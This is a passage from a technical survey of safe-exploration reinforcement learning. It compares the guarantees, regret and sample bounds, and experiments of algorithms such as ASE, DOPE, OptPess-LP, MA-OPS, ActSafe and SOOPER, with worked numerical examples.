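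If the agent knows that every possible outcome of an action has probability at least τ, it can rule out an outcome it has never seen once its estimation error is small enough. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the agent has never seen a fall. If its estimates are off by less than 0.05, the true probability of a fall is below 0.05 and so must be zero. ASE is stricter and requires an error below τ/2.

Meeting this requirement takes many trials. ASE's intervals use essentially the same formula as the common uncertainty sets discussed for E4, so the error after n trials shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 states, τ = 0.05 and a 10⁻¹⁰ chance that an interval is wrong, the agent needs about 295,000 trials if the analogy is perfect and about 1.2 million if the analogy has a distance of τ/4. Most of these trials are needed to estimate the probabilities accurately. The agent needs far fewer to learn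 which outcomes can occur, since an outcome with a probability of 0.05 has only about a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of never appearing in 450 trials.

The designer must also set τ correctly. If a fall actually has a probability of one in a million, there is a 74% chance that it never appears in 295,000 trials, and ASE would then treat it as impossible.

### What the theorem guarantees

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes an action with a negative reward, however long it runs. In addition, the number of steps at which its expected future reward is more than ε below that of the best safe policy is at most of order

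H m S A ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − γ)).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is a planning horizon that depends on the travel time and the discount factor, and m is the number of trials that ASE records for each action. The order of m is (S + ln(SA/e))/e², where e is the smallest of τ, ε(1 − γ)² and 1/H². For 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = δ = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and a travel time of 20 steps, the bound is about 10¹⁶ steps, ignoring constants. Roderick and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, and it does not account for the benefit of exploring only along the route.

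The safety guarantee can cover an endless run because the agent calculates only finitely many intervals. It updates the interval for each state-action pair at most m times, which gives at most SAm intervals. Each is wrong with probability at most δ/(2SAm), so the chance that any is ever wrong is at most δ/2. A separate guarantee for each step would be far weaker, because small risks add up over a long run.

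### Experiments on islands and platforms

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two small simulated environments. The first is a grid with five islands surrounded by dangerous squares, and the agent has to jump between islands to reach its goal. In this grid, the same action is analogous when taken in nearby squares. The second is a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete, where a bad jump makes a later fall unavoidable. Here, the same action is analogous at different horizontal positions on the same type of surface, if the rest of the state is the same.

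The researchers compared ASE with three standard methods that have no safety rule: MBIE, which explores optimistically; R-Max, which tries everything; and ε-greedy, which sometimes acts at random. All three could also use the analogies. The researchers also built safe versions of R-Max and ε-greedy, which take only certified actions, and a version of ASE that expands its safe set in all directions. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each method's agent reached over five trials.

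| Method | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the other safe methods | 0 | 0 |

ASE also took far fewer suboptimal steps than the other safe methods before it settled on a good policy. In the platform game, it practised only in the part of the starting area useful for its route, while the safe version of R-Max explored much more widely.

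The comparison with the other safe methods is good evidence that following the route saves time. The evidence for safety is weaker, because a method that failed in 45% of its runs would still have a 5% chance of completing five runs without a failure. The researchers also designed both environments and the analogies for them, so the tests do not show how well ASE would do when someone has to guess the analogies.

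### No dangerous action, or a small expected cost?

ASE's guarantee is stricter than a budget on expected cost. Suppose each dangerous action has a cost of 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total cost of an ASE run is zero. In the remaining runs the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the expected discounted total is at most δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, ASE therefore meets a budget of 0.1. Meeting that budget does not imply ASE's guarantee, because an agent can meet it and still take a dangerous action in one run out of ten.

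ASE's stricter guarantee also rules out more actions. If a jump has a 5% chance of ending in a dangerous action with a cost of 1, a budget of 0.1 allows the agent to make it once, but ASE never certifies it. A single fall from the practice rope rules out the same step on the real one. If every route to the goal carries some risk, an ASE agent will never reach it. ASE also can't limit harm that builds up gradually, such as wear, because it treats each action as either dangerous or harmless.

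### If the similarity assumption is wrong

In the warehouse example, the operator assumed that the floor's strength changes by at most 0.5 tonnes per metre. If the strength drops by 1 tonne per metre above an old cellar, a spot 4 metres away that the robot has certified might bear no weight. Assuming a limit of 2 tonnes per metre would be safer, but the first measurement would then certify a radius of only 1 metre.

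The conference reviewers of *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* raised this problem in 2016. One asked how anyone would know the constant L in a real application, and pointed out that safety often changes abruptly, for example where a robot hits an obstacle. Another asked how sensitive the results were to the settings of the Gaussian process, which are not known in advance. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that they had to tune these settings for the Mars test to get both safety and good exploration.

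ASE does not require smoothness, but its analogies must be very accurate. An outcome that is possible for only one of two actions adds at least τ to the distance between them, so a designer who puts that distance at τ/4 is claiming that both actions have the same possible outcomes.

Suppose the designer sets Δ to zero, but the real rope is damp and the walker slips off it on 5% of steps. More practice on the dry rope makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate for the real rope. ASE still certifies the real rope as safe, even though a walker who crosses it in 20 steps has a 64% chance of falling.

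Even if the walker survived a slip, ASE would not correct the mistake at first. It estimates each action from whichever data give the narrowest interval, and here those data come from the many practice steps. It also never removes an action from its safe set. In the version of SafeMDP with the proof, certified states stay certified too. A designer could add a check that compares the results of newly certified actions with the analogy's predictions and withdraws the certificate if they disagree. But the data for this check can come only from the real rope, so it helps only if the first mistakes there are not fatal.

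## What does zero violation cost in reward and in samples?

An agent that already knows a policy whose average cost is below the budget can try an unfamiliar action without first certifying it. It uses the action in some episodes and the known policy in the others, and keeps the share of trials small enough that the average cost stays within the budget even in the worst case. This approach suits harms that an operator is willing to average across episodes, and it needs no measure of similarity between actions. Until the agent has enough data, it earns less reward than it could because it has to limit its use of good actions too.

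Most of this research is about an agent that learns over K episodes of H steps each and knows the expected cost of a baseline policy. "Zero violation" means that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the budget.

### Mixing a new action with the baseline

Suppose the budget is 0.5 per episode and the baseline has an expected cost of 0.2. A new action has a true cost of 0.6, but the agent can tell from its data only that the cost is at most 0.9. If the agent uses the new action with probability p and the baseline otherwise, its expected cost is at most 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p). This stays within the budget if p is at most 0.3/0.7, or 43%. At that limit the true expected cost is 0.37, so 0.13 of the budget goes unused. With more data, the upper estimate approaches 0.6 and the limit on p rises towards 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

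In general, the largest permitted share is

p = ζ₀ / (ζ₀ + e),

where ζ₀ is the baseline's slack and e is the amount by which the action's upper estimate exceeds the budget. A baseline with a cost of 0.45 would allow the new action only 11% of the time at first and 33% in the end. A baseline with a cost of exactly 0.5 would not allow it at all, so the agent would never learn anything about it. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) cites a proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, no algorithm can satisfy the constraints in every episode with high probability and also keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes, even in problems with a single state.

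If the new action earns a reward of 1 and the baseline earns nothing, the agent earns 0.43 per episode at first, compared with 0.75 for the best feasible policy. Pessimism about cost also discourages the agent from running the trials that would close this gap, because the least-tried actions have the highest upper estimates of cost. Most algorithms therefore add optimism about reward, which encourages the agent to try those actions.

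The guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole. If the agent picks at random at the start of each episode, 43% of its episodes use an action with an expected cost of 0.6, which is over the budget. An operator who wants the expected cost to stay within budget in every episode, whichever action is picked, needs a different guarantee.

### How OptPess-LP plans an episode

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turned this idea into an algorithm for unknown transitions, rewards and costs. OptPess-LP takes the baseline and its expected cost as inputs. In each episode it does the following:

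1. It updates its average estimates and computes an error radius β for each action in each state at each step. The radius shrinks like 1/√n after n trials.
2. It raises every estimated cost by (1 + SH)β, where S is the number of states. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The SH covers the transitions, because each of S probabilities may be off by β, and landing in the wrong state can change the remaining cost by up to H.
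3. It evaluates the baseline with these raised costs. If the total is at least halfway between the baseline's true cost and the budget, it runs the baseline again.
4. Otherwise, it solves a linear programme for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose raised cost is within the budget, and runs that policy.

Step 3 is needed because the linear programme evaluates every policy with the raised costs, including the baseline that the agent already knows is safe. At first these costs put even the baseline over the budget, so the programme has no solution. With a budget of 0.5 and a baseline cost of 0.2, the agent runs the baseline until its raised cost falls below 0.35. After that, the baseline and policies close to it always fit within the budget.

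The raised costs may still exclude the optimal policy, so the agent needs a larger reward bonus than an unconstrained learner does. Let w be the total penalty that step 2 adds along the optimal policy's path. The estimates themselves may be too high by another w, so the policy's raised cost can exceed the budget by up to 2w. The baseline's raised cost leaves at least ζ₀/2 unused. A mixture can therefore follow the optimal policy with probability

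q = (ζ₀/2) / (ζ₀/2 + 2w).

The mixture earns at most (1 − q)H less reward than the optimal policy, and it collects at least a share q of the bonus along the optimal path. To make up the loss, the bonus must be at least (1 − q)H/(qw) = 4H/ζ₀ times the penalty. OptPess-LP adds 1 to this factor to cover errors in the estimated rewards. With this bonus, the planned value is never below the true optimum, and any shortfall comes from bonuses that shrink as the data grow.

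Slack therefore affects the regret through both the size of the bonus and the length of the initial phase. The bonus gives a regret of order H³√(S³AK)/ζ₀, where A is the number of actions. In the initial phase, the agent runs the baseline for up to about H⁴S³A/min(ζ₀, ζ₀²) episodes. Both expressions omit constants and logarithms. Liu, Zhou and colleagues show that the method can be adapted if the agent does not know the baseline's exact cost.

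### DOPE and its second source of optimism

The penalties in OptPess-LP are very large. With 20 states and 10 steps, it raises each cost by 201 times the error radius, although no single cost exceeds 1 before the penalty. *DOPE* (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration; Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reduces the penalties and adds more optimism.

DOPE gives each transition probability its own interval, which is narrow if the outcome almost always or almost never occurs. The cost penalty is the error in the cost estimate plus H times the sum of the half-widths of these intervals. For a robot that nearly always moves as commanded, this sum is much smaller than S times a single radius shared by all transitions.

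DOPE uses OptCMDP's extended linear programme to choose the transition model and the policy together. Without a penalty, this choice can make an unsafe policy look safe. A policy's true cost can exceed its cost in the chosen model by at most H times the half-widths along its path. DOPE's penalty includes that amount, so a policy whose penalised cost is within the budget in the chosen model is also within the budget in the real environment.

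The agent runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/ζ₀², then solves the extended programme before each later episode. Its regret is of order H³S√(AK)/ζ₀, which is lower than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of √S. OptCMDP has a regret of order H²S√(AK), so requiring zero violation multiplies the regret bound by H/ζ₀. With H = 10 steps, this factor is 2.5 for a slack ζ₀ of 4 and 100 for a slack of 0.1.

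### DOPE in two small simulations

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptCMDP, OptPess-LP and AlwaysSafe, averaging 20 runs in each environment. AlwaysSafe is an earlier method that tightens the budget by a rule of thumb, and it works only if the designer can separate the safety-related part of the model from the rest.

In the first environment, three states lie on a circle, and the agent can move to the next state or stay. Staying has a safety cost of 1, and an episode of six steps has a budget of 3. The environment makes sense if the agent also earns a reward equal to the state's number when it stays. An agent that starts in state 1 should then move twice, stay in state 3 for three steps, and move on. The paper instead describes the number as a cost to minimise, which would make the problem trivial, because an agent that always moves would incur no cost of either kind.

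The second environment models media streaming. A device can request a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9 at each step, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. The aim is to keep a buffer of up to 20 packets from running empty. Each use of the fast service has a cost of 1, and each 10-step episode has a budget of 5.

OptCMDP had low regret in both environments but was the only method that exceeded the budget. DOPE's regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes, K, while it ran the baseline, and then slowed to the predicted √K rate. OptPess-LP stayed in this first phase longer than DOPE, and regret growth didn't slow for either version of AlwaysSafe in the first environment. Less cautious baselines lowered DOPE's regret only moderately.

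The formulas for the two initial phases may explain why OptPess-LP took so long. The streaming problem has 21 states and 2 actions, and the baseline's cost of 1 leaves a slack of 4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give about 550,000 episodes for DOPE and 46 million for OptPess-LP. These are upper bounds, so the actual phases may be shorter.

The researchers computed the baselines by solving each CMDP with its budget cut to 20% of the true value. This required the true model, which an operator would not have, so the experiments show how well DOPE uses a baseline but not how hard it is to find one.

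### When a safe policy exists but nobody knows it

Liu, Zhou and colleagues present a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for when an operator has good reason to think that some policy keeps its cost below the budget but doesn't know which one. The agent is given a below-budget cost that some policy can achieve, but it has no policy to fall back on.

This algorithm is optimistic about both reward and cost, and gets all its caution from a margin εₖ that it subtracts from the budget in episode k. It plans with the current multiplier λ and then updates it:

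λ ← max(0, λ + Ĉ + εₖ − d),

where Ĉ is the optimistic estimate of the policy's cost. If the budget is 3 and the margin is 0.3, the multiplier keeps rising until the estimated cost falls below 2.7. The margin shrinks roughly like 1/√k. Early on it is larger than the slack, so no policy can meet the tighter budget. A linear programme would then have no solution, but the agent can still find the best policy for any given multiplier by dynamic programming.

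The regret is of the same order as for OptPess-LP, and the total violation stays below a constant however long the agent runs. But Liu, Zhou and colleagues calculate total violation by adding up each episode's signed difference from the budget and counting a negative sum as zero. Later episodes that are under budget can therefore offset early ones that are over it, and the margins are large enough for this to happen.

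The constant is also very large. Under the published formula, the margin in the streaming problem takes more than a billion episodes to fall to half the slack, and the violation bound is larger than H times that number of episodes. The more recent constant bounds for FlexDOME and CV-OPS do not let later episodes offset violations in earlier ones.

Müller and colleagues show that a simple change to their damped multiplier method makes it strictly safe in most episodes, but they acknowledge that no such method can be safe in every episode.

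### Tighter penalties in DOPE+

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) keeps DOPE's structure but estimates the effect of transition errors more carefully. DOPE assumes that landing in the wrong state can change the remaining cost by H at each of H steps, for a total of H². But the variances at the individual steps add up to the variance of the episode's total cost, which is at most of order H². The standard deviations therefore add up to at most order √(H × H²), or H^1.5.

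The resulting algorithm, DOPE+, has regret of order H^2.5 S√(AK)/ζ₀, again with zero violation. For episodes of 100 steps, this bound is 10 times lower than DOPE's. If the slack is proportional to H, it exceeds the lower bound for unconstrained problems only by a factor of √S.

However, the gain appears only late in learning. One term in DOPE+'s penalty is 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. With H = 10 steps and S = 20 states, that term alone drops below 1 only after more than 10¹¹ visits.

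Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in DOPE's proof. The proof requires that penalties never grow, so that once the baseline becomes a solution, it remains one. But DOPE's penalty depends on the estimated variance, which can rise. For example, if an outcome first occurs on trial 10,001 and the logarithmic factor is 20, the half-width for that outcome rises from 0.0093 to 0.0102. A slightly larger penalty that depends only on the number of trials repairs the proof without changing the order of the regret.

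### Large state spaces and changing rewards

All of these algorithms keep separate estimates for each state, which becomes impossible when there are too many states. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) instead assume that rewards, costs and transitions are linear functions of m known features. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, is the first in this setting to combine zero violation in every episode with regret of order √K and a computing time that does not depend on the number of states.

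Their agent runs the baseline only while its uncertainty about the baseline's own cost exceeds half the slack. For a single-step version of the problem, they prove that the agent runs the baseline in only about (log K)/ζ₀² episodes, ignoring the dependence on the number of features. When the uncertainty is lower, the agent uses policies that favour actions with a high score, which combines optimistic reward with λ times a pessimistic estimate of safety. It finds a suitable λ by repeatedly halving an interval.

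The regret over K episodes is of order H⁴√(m⁵K)/ζ₀. With m = 10 features, H = 10 steps per episode and a slack of ζ₀ = 1, this falls below the largest possible regret only after about 10¹¹ episodes, even if the hidden constant is 1.

Zuo and Stradi let the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the costs still follow a fixed distribution. They also ask whether a poor baseline has to hold the agent back forever. Some other policy may have far more slack, and an agent that found it could use it as a new baseline. Let ζ be the largest slack of any policy. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, begins by looking for a policy with at least half that slack and ignores reward while it does so:

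1. It finds the policy with the most slack in an optimistic model, which also gives an upper estimate of ζ.
2. It computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's slack. If this is at least half the upper estimate, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, it mixes the policy with the baseline, using the same formula for the share as in the 43% example, and runs the mixture until it has one more episode of data from the new policy.

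If the original baseline already has half the estimated ζ, the agent keeps it. The search takes on the order of 1/(ζ₀ζ) episodes and stays within the budget throughout. The total regret is of order √K/ζ + 1/(ζ₀ζ), ignoring the dependence on problem size.

With ζ₀ = 0.05, ζ = 0.3 and a million episodes, the √K term falls from 20,000 to 3,333, and the search adds only 67. Including the problem-size factors changes this comparison, because they are much larger for the search. With 20 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the full bound for MA-OPS is better than the bound without a search only after about 5 × 10¹⁰ episodes, if the hidden constants are equal.

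### Why the factor of 1/ζ is unavoidable

Zuo and Stradi also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm with zero violation can improve on either term in general. Their proof uses two pairs of environments that look almost alike.

In the first pair of environments, one action clearly earns the most reward. In one environment, its cost is exactly at the budget, so the agent should always use it. In the other, its cost exceeds the budget by about 1/√K, a difference too small to detect reliably in K episodes. To be safe in both, the agent must sometimes use another action, whose cost is below the budget by a slack ζ. With K = 10,000 and ζ = 0.1, the excess is 0.01, so the agent must use the safer action in 0.01/0.11, or about 9%, of episodes. That is about 900 episodes, close to √K/ζ = 1,000. If the first action's cost is exactly at the budget, all of these episodes lose reward unnecessarily.

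The second pair shows why learning takes longer with a poor baseline. Two actions both earn a high reward. One has a large slack of ζ and the other is unsafe, and the agent does not know which is which. A policy that is safe either way can use them with a total probability of only about ζ₀/ζ, and each trial gives information of order ζ². The agent therefore gains about ζ₀ζ of information per episode and needs about 1/(ζ₀ζ) episodes to tell the two apart. With ζ₀ = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, that is about 1,000 episodes.

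Kitamura and colleagues listed as an open question whether a zero-violation algorithm could have a √K term without a factor for the slack. Zuo and Stradi state their result for rewards that may change, but their proof outline uses actions with fixed rewards, so the factor appears unavoidable in that case too.

### Limits on every step

The algorithm of Zuo and colleagues for limits on each step, called SVAE, needs no baseline but can exceed the limit while it learns.

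An action is safe in this setting if its mean cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to also has a safe action. Working backwards from the last step gives the set of safe states and actions. SVAE first includes all actions in its estimate of this set, then removes actions as the data rule them out.

A limit can make learning about reward easier. Suppose a robot can take a corridor that always leads to the same place or a lift that stops at a random floor. If the limit rules out the lift, the robot no longer has to average over the floors to learn what a route is worth. Zuo and colleagues prove that transitions add variance of at most ¼ × g² × b to the reward, where g is the largest difference in future reward between possible next states and b is the largest number of random moves on a safe path. If no safe policy has any variance in its total reward, regret grows only as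 a power of log K. The agent still has to learn which actions are unsafe, and they prove that this learning is unavoidable as well.

| Algorithm and setting | Known in advance | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, fixed rewards | Baseline with slack ζ₀ | H³√(S³AK)/ζ₀ | Zero |
| DOPE, fixed rewards | Baseline with slack ζ₀ | H³S√(AK)/ζ₀ | Zero |
| DOPE+, fixed rewards | Baseline with slack ζ₀ | H^2.5 S√(AK)/ζ₀ | Zero |
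| OptPess-PrimalDual, fixed rewards | Some policy has slack ζ₀ | H³√(S³AK)/ζ₀ | Constant, as a signed total |
| OPSE-LCMDP, m linear features | Baseline with slack ζ₀, and the features | H⁴√(m⁵K)/ζ₀ | Zero |
| MA-OPS, changing rewards | Baseline with slack ζ₀ | H³S√(AK)/ζ | Zero |
| SVAE, limit on each step | A safe policy exists | √K at worst | H√(SAK), as a sum of excesses |

The table omits constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with √K. The violation is zero with high probability.

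### How many samples a good policy takes

*Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) gave early PAC bounds on the number of samples an agent needs to return a good policy in a CMDP. The bounds use relaxed feasibility, with the same tolerance ε for the reward and each budget.

Their first algorithm queries a generative model, or simulator, equally often for every state-action pair, builds an uncertainty set around the observed frequencies, and solves the extended linear programme. The set is necessary because the estimated CMDP on its own may have no feasible policy, even if the true one does. With N constraints, the total number of samples is at most

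(256/ε²) S²AH³ ln(12(N + 2)SAH/δ),

where δ is the probability of failure.

The sample bound grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints because the same samples are used to estimate every cost. With 20 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.1, going from one constraint to 100 raises the bound by only about 30%. The bound grows with the square of the number of states because the proof requires accurate estimates for all policies at once. In an unconstrained problem, the proof can focus on the optimal policy, which dynamic programming identifies.

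Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, remove the extra factor of S. They solve a series of unconstrained problems with a changing multiplier and return the mixture of the resulting policies, so the sharper estimates for unconstrained problems apply to each one. For discounted problems with a simulator, they prove that the number of samples is of order

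- SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) with relaxed feasibility,
- SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) with strict feasibility.

The relaxed bound matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, it is about 1,000 samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while E4's proof requires 5 × 10²² visits per state in a problem with 100 states and 5 actions.

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends the relaxed bound to several constraints, which adds a factor for the number of constraints. The bound from HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints but has an extra factor of S, the number of states, so it is better in this respect only when there are many constraints and few states.

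### Why strict feasibility costs more when slack is small

Strict feasibility requires a safety margin Δ below the budget. The margin can cost up to Δ/((1 − γ)ζ) of reward, because the optimal policy and the policy with slack can differ in value by as much as 1/(1 − γ). To lose no more than ε, the agent needs

Δ ≤ ε(1 − γ)ζ.

The error in the estimated cost must be smaller than this margin, so replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)ζ in the relaxed bound gives the strict one. Because halving an error takes four times as many samples, the strict bound is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²).

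The strict bound is therefore 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times the relaxed one. With γ = 0.9, that factor is about 11 for a slack of 3, 100 for a slack of 1, and 10,000 for a slack of 0.1. If ε and the slack are both 0.1, the strict bound requires estimating the total cost to within 0.001, which takes about a billion samples per state-action pair.

Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm cannot avoid this. They construct a set of CMDPs that differ only in the probability of one transition. The most rewarding policy is just within the budget in some and just over it in others. An algorithm that cannot tell which case it faces must either risk a violation or choose a safer policy that earns much less. The difference may lie in any state-action pair, so the algorithm has to sample every pair often enough to detect it.

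The algorithm can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional samples, so ζ doesn't have to be known in advance. For the long-run average reward per step, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also finds a factor of 1/ζ² under strict feasibility.

### Why querying a simulator is not safe exploration

A sample from a simulator counts the same whether the action is safe or dangerous. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the relaxed bound is about 100,000 samples for every state-action pair, including any in which a robot drives off a ledge. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot the first attempt could destroy it. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues introduce their second algorithm, which learns by acting, by noting that some states may be impossible to reach on demand and others may be too dangerous to sample often.

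The bounds also assume that the simulator draws outcomes from the true transition probabilities, and more samples cannot correct a simulator that doesn't. Strict feasibility leaves little room for such errors. With γ = 0.9, a constant error of 0.0001 in the cost of each step adds up to 0.001, which is the whole margin for a slack of 0.1.

Liu, Li and Yang prove that an agent that learns by acting in the environment, without a simulator, needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes to return a strictly feasible policy. They conclude that learning this way is as easy as learning from a simulator, but this comparison covers only the number of samples. Strict feasibility applies to the returned policy, so the training episodes can still violate the constraints.

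### Exploring safely before the reward is known

In reward-free exploration, the agent first explores without a reward signal and then has to plan well for any reward it is given. This would suit a warehouse robot whose tasks change every week. In the safe version, the agent must also stay within a cost budget while it explores.

A baseline with slack makes this possible through the same mixing as before. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the baseline has a cost of 0.2, and no policy has a cost above 1 per episode. The agent can run any policy in 37.5% of its episodes and the baseline in the rest. If some policy reaches a distant storeroom in 10% of episodes, the mixture reaches it in at least 3.75%. Collecting 1,000 visits therefore takes up to about 27,000 episodes instead of 10,000. It takes fewer once better cost estimates let the agent run that policy in a larger share of episodes.

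*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) presents algorithms that use a safe baseline to keep every exploration policy within the budget with high probability. Their sample bounds match those for unconstrained exploration up to constant factors. This result is stronger than a PAC bound alone because it limits the expected cost of exploration as well as the number of samples.

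## Do the guarantees carry over to continuous states and neural networks?

Most of the proofs so far rely on counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Once the counts are high enough, a state becomes known or an interval becomes narrow. In a continuous space, such as the possible positions and speeds of a car, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the counts barely grow. Safety proofs for continuous spaces instead rely on strong assumptions about how smoothly the environment behaves. These proofs do not cover the algorithms that run on robots, which use neural networks.

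### Replacing counts with a measure of uncertainty

Dividing the space into cells and counting visits to each cell rarely helps. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, test their method on a remote-controlled race car with seven state variables and two action variables. Ten intervals per variable would give a billion cells. The researchers collected 25,000 transitions before the car began to learn, which could cover at most 0.0025% of the cells.

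The alternative is to learn a function that predicts motion. The next state is f(s, a) plus random noise, where f is unknown. The continuous methods predict f with a Gaussian process, as SafeMDP did for the safety of grid squares. After n episodes, the model's mean is μₙ(s, a) and its standard deviation is σₙ(s, a). The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(s, a)

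for every state and action, after every episode. The functions that satisfy this condition form the uncertainty set.

Smoothness is what allows data from one state to narrow the interval at another. As in SafeMDP, the designer has to supply a kernel and a bound B on how irregular f can be. In Vignola and colleagues' version,

βₙ = B + √( 2(Γ + 1 + ln(D/δ)) ),

where D is the number of state variables and Γ is the most information that the data so far could give about f. With B = 1, Γ = 50, D = 7 and δ = 0.1, the interval extends 11.5 standard deviations on each side.

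Small prediction errors can still add up to a large error in cost. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the model's prediction is off by 0.001. The predicted and true distributions of the next state then differ by at most about 1% in probability. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of sending the run somewhere else, and each such change can alter the cost by up to 100 units, the worst-case error is 100 units, which is as much as the whole episode can cost. The bound gets worse as the noise gets smaller, because the two distributions overlap less. Vignola and colleagues note that a proof that doesn't assume Gaussian noise would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

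### Lyapunov functions, Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and co-authors used Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory, to extend safe learning to continuous states. A Lyapunov function v(s) measures how far the system is from a resting point. If a policy lowers v at every step from every state with v(s) ≤ c, a system that starts in that region can never leave it.

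A learned model can certify such a region. Suppose v is the distance |s| from the resting point, and the model predicts that the next distance will be 0.8|s|, with an error of at most 0.05s². The distance must shrink when 0.05|s| is below 0.2, so every state within 4 units is safe. If new data halve the error bound, the safe region extends to 8 units.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out two practical limits of the 2017 method. The method needs someone to reset the system by hand at every time step, and it checks the condition on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, a grid over four variables has 100 million points. The guarantee also covers staying in a region, not keeping a total cost within a budget.

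Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and co-authors published in the same year, needs no model of the environment. It repeatedly updates a neural-network policy, each time trying to maximize the estimated gain in reward while keeping the estimated cost within the budget. It also keeps each new policy close to the previous one so that both estimates remain accurate. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, credit CPO with the initial guarantees for safe exploration in CMDPs, but add that these guarantees rely on exact gradients, which an agent in an unknown environment can only estimate.

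Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released in 2019, became a common test for such methods. In its PointGoal tasks, a robot earns reward for getting closer to a goal. It incurs a cost of 1 at any step on which it hits a vase, knocks one into motion or stands in a hazard zone. The positions of the robot, goal, vases and hazards change at random between episodes, so the robot can't memorise a route.

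The 2019 comparison trained every method from scratch. Methods with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier brought their average cost close to the limit by the end of training, while CPO often stayed above it because of its approximations. All the methods accumulated a lot of cost during training. More recent studies use a stricter test. They start each method from a safe policy and report the highest cost at any point in training.

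### Exploring first with ActSafe

*ActSafe* (2024) combines a Gaussian process model with a pessimistic cost constraint. The agent first explores without regard to reward, choosing policies that visit places where the model is uncertain, but only if those policies satisfy the constraint under that uncertainty. It then switches to earning reward. The guarantee covers the safety of every episode and the quality of the final policy, but not the reward earned while exploring. Like the later methods, it requires a calibrated model and a safe policy to start from.

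The ActSafe paper tested the role of pessimism on a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. It compared ActSafe with a version that planned using only the average prediction, and with OPAX, an exploration method that has no safety constraint. ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning, while both of the others did. OPAX and ActSafe covered the possible states about equally well, so the constraint did not stop the agent from exploring, but it lowered the final reward below that of the other two methods.

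Finding the worst model in the uncertainty set is intractable for continuous dynamics, so the planner only approximates the problem in the theorem. Vignola and colleagues argue that such approximations lose the original guarantee. In Safety Gym tests with camera images as input, ActSafe uses a neural network in place of the Gaussian process.

### Falling back on a baseline policy

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a baseline policy, which might come from a simulator or old data. The baseline must stay within the budget in every model in the initial uncertainty set. The agent follows a less conservative policy for as long as it can still switch back to the baseline without exceeding the budget.

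Before each action a, at step t, the agent adds up two amounts:

(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ × (pessimistic cost of taking a and then following the baseline).

If the sum is below the budget d, the agent takes the action; otherwise the baseline chooses the action. Suppose the budget is 10, γ is 0.99 and the agent has incurred a discounted cost of 4 after 20 steps. An action with a pessimistic cost of 6 gives a sum of 8.9, so the agent may take it. An action with a pessimistic cost of 8 gives 10.5, so the baseline chooses instead.

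This rule lets the agent go to places that the baseline would avoid. It resembles E4's check before each step of wandering, except that E4 has to compute an escape policy and SOOPER already has one.

To avoid searching for the worst model, SOOPER simulates the baseline in the average model and adds a penalty of λ times the model's standard deviation at every step. The theorem requires

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √D) β / σ_w,

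where σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise and C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, D = 7, β = 10 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is about 36,000. Under a budget of 10, the agent could then leave the baseline only if the model's total discounted uncertainty along the path were below 0.0003.

### How SOOPER learns to need the baseline less

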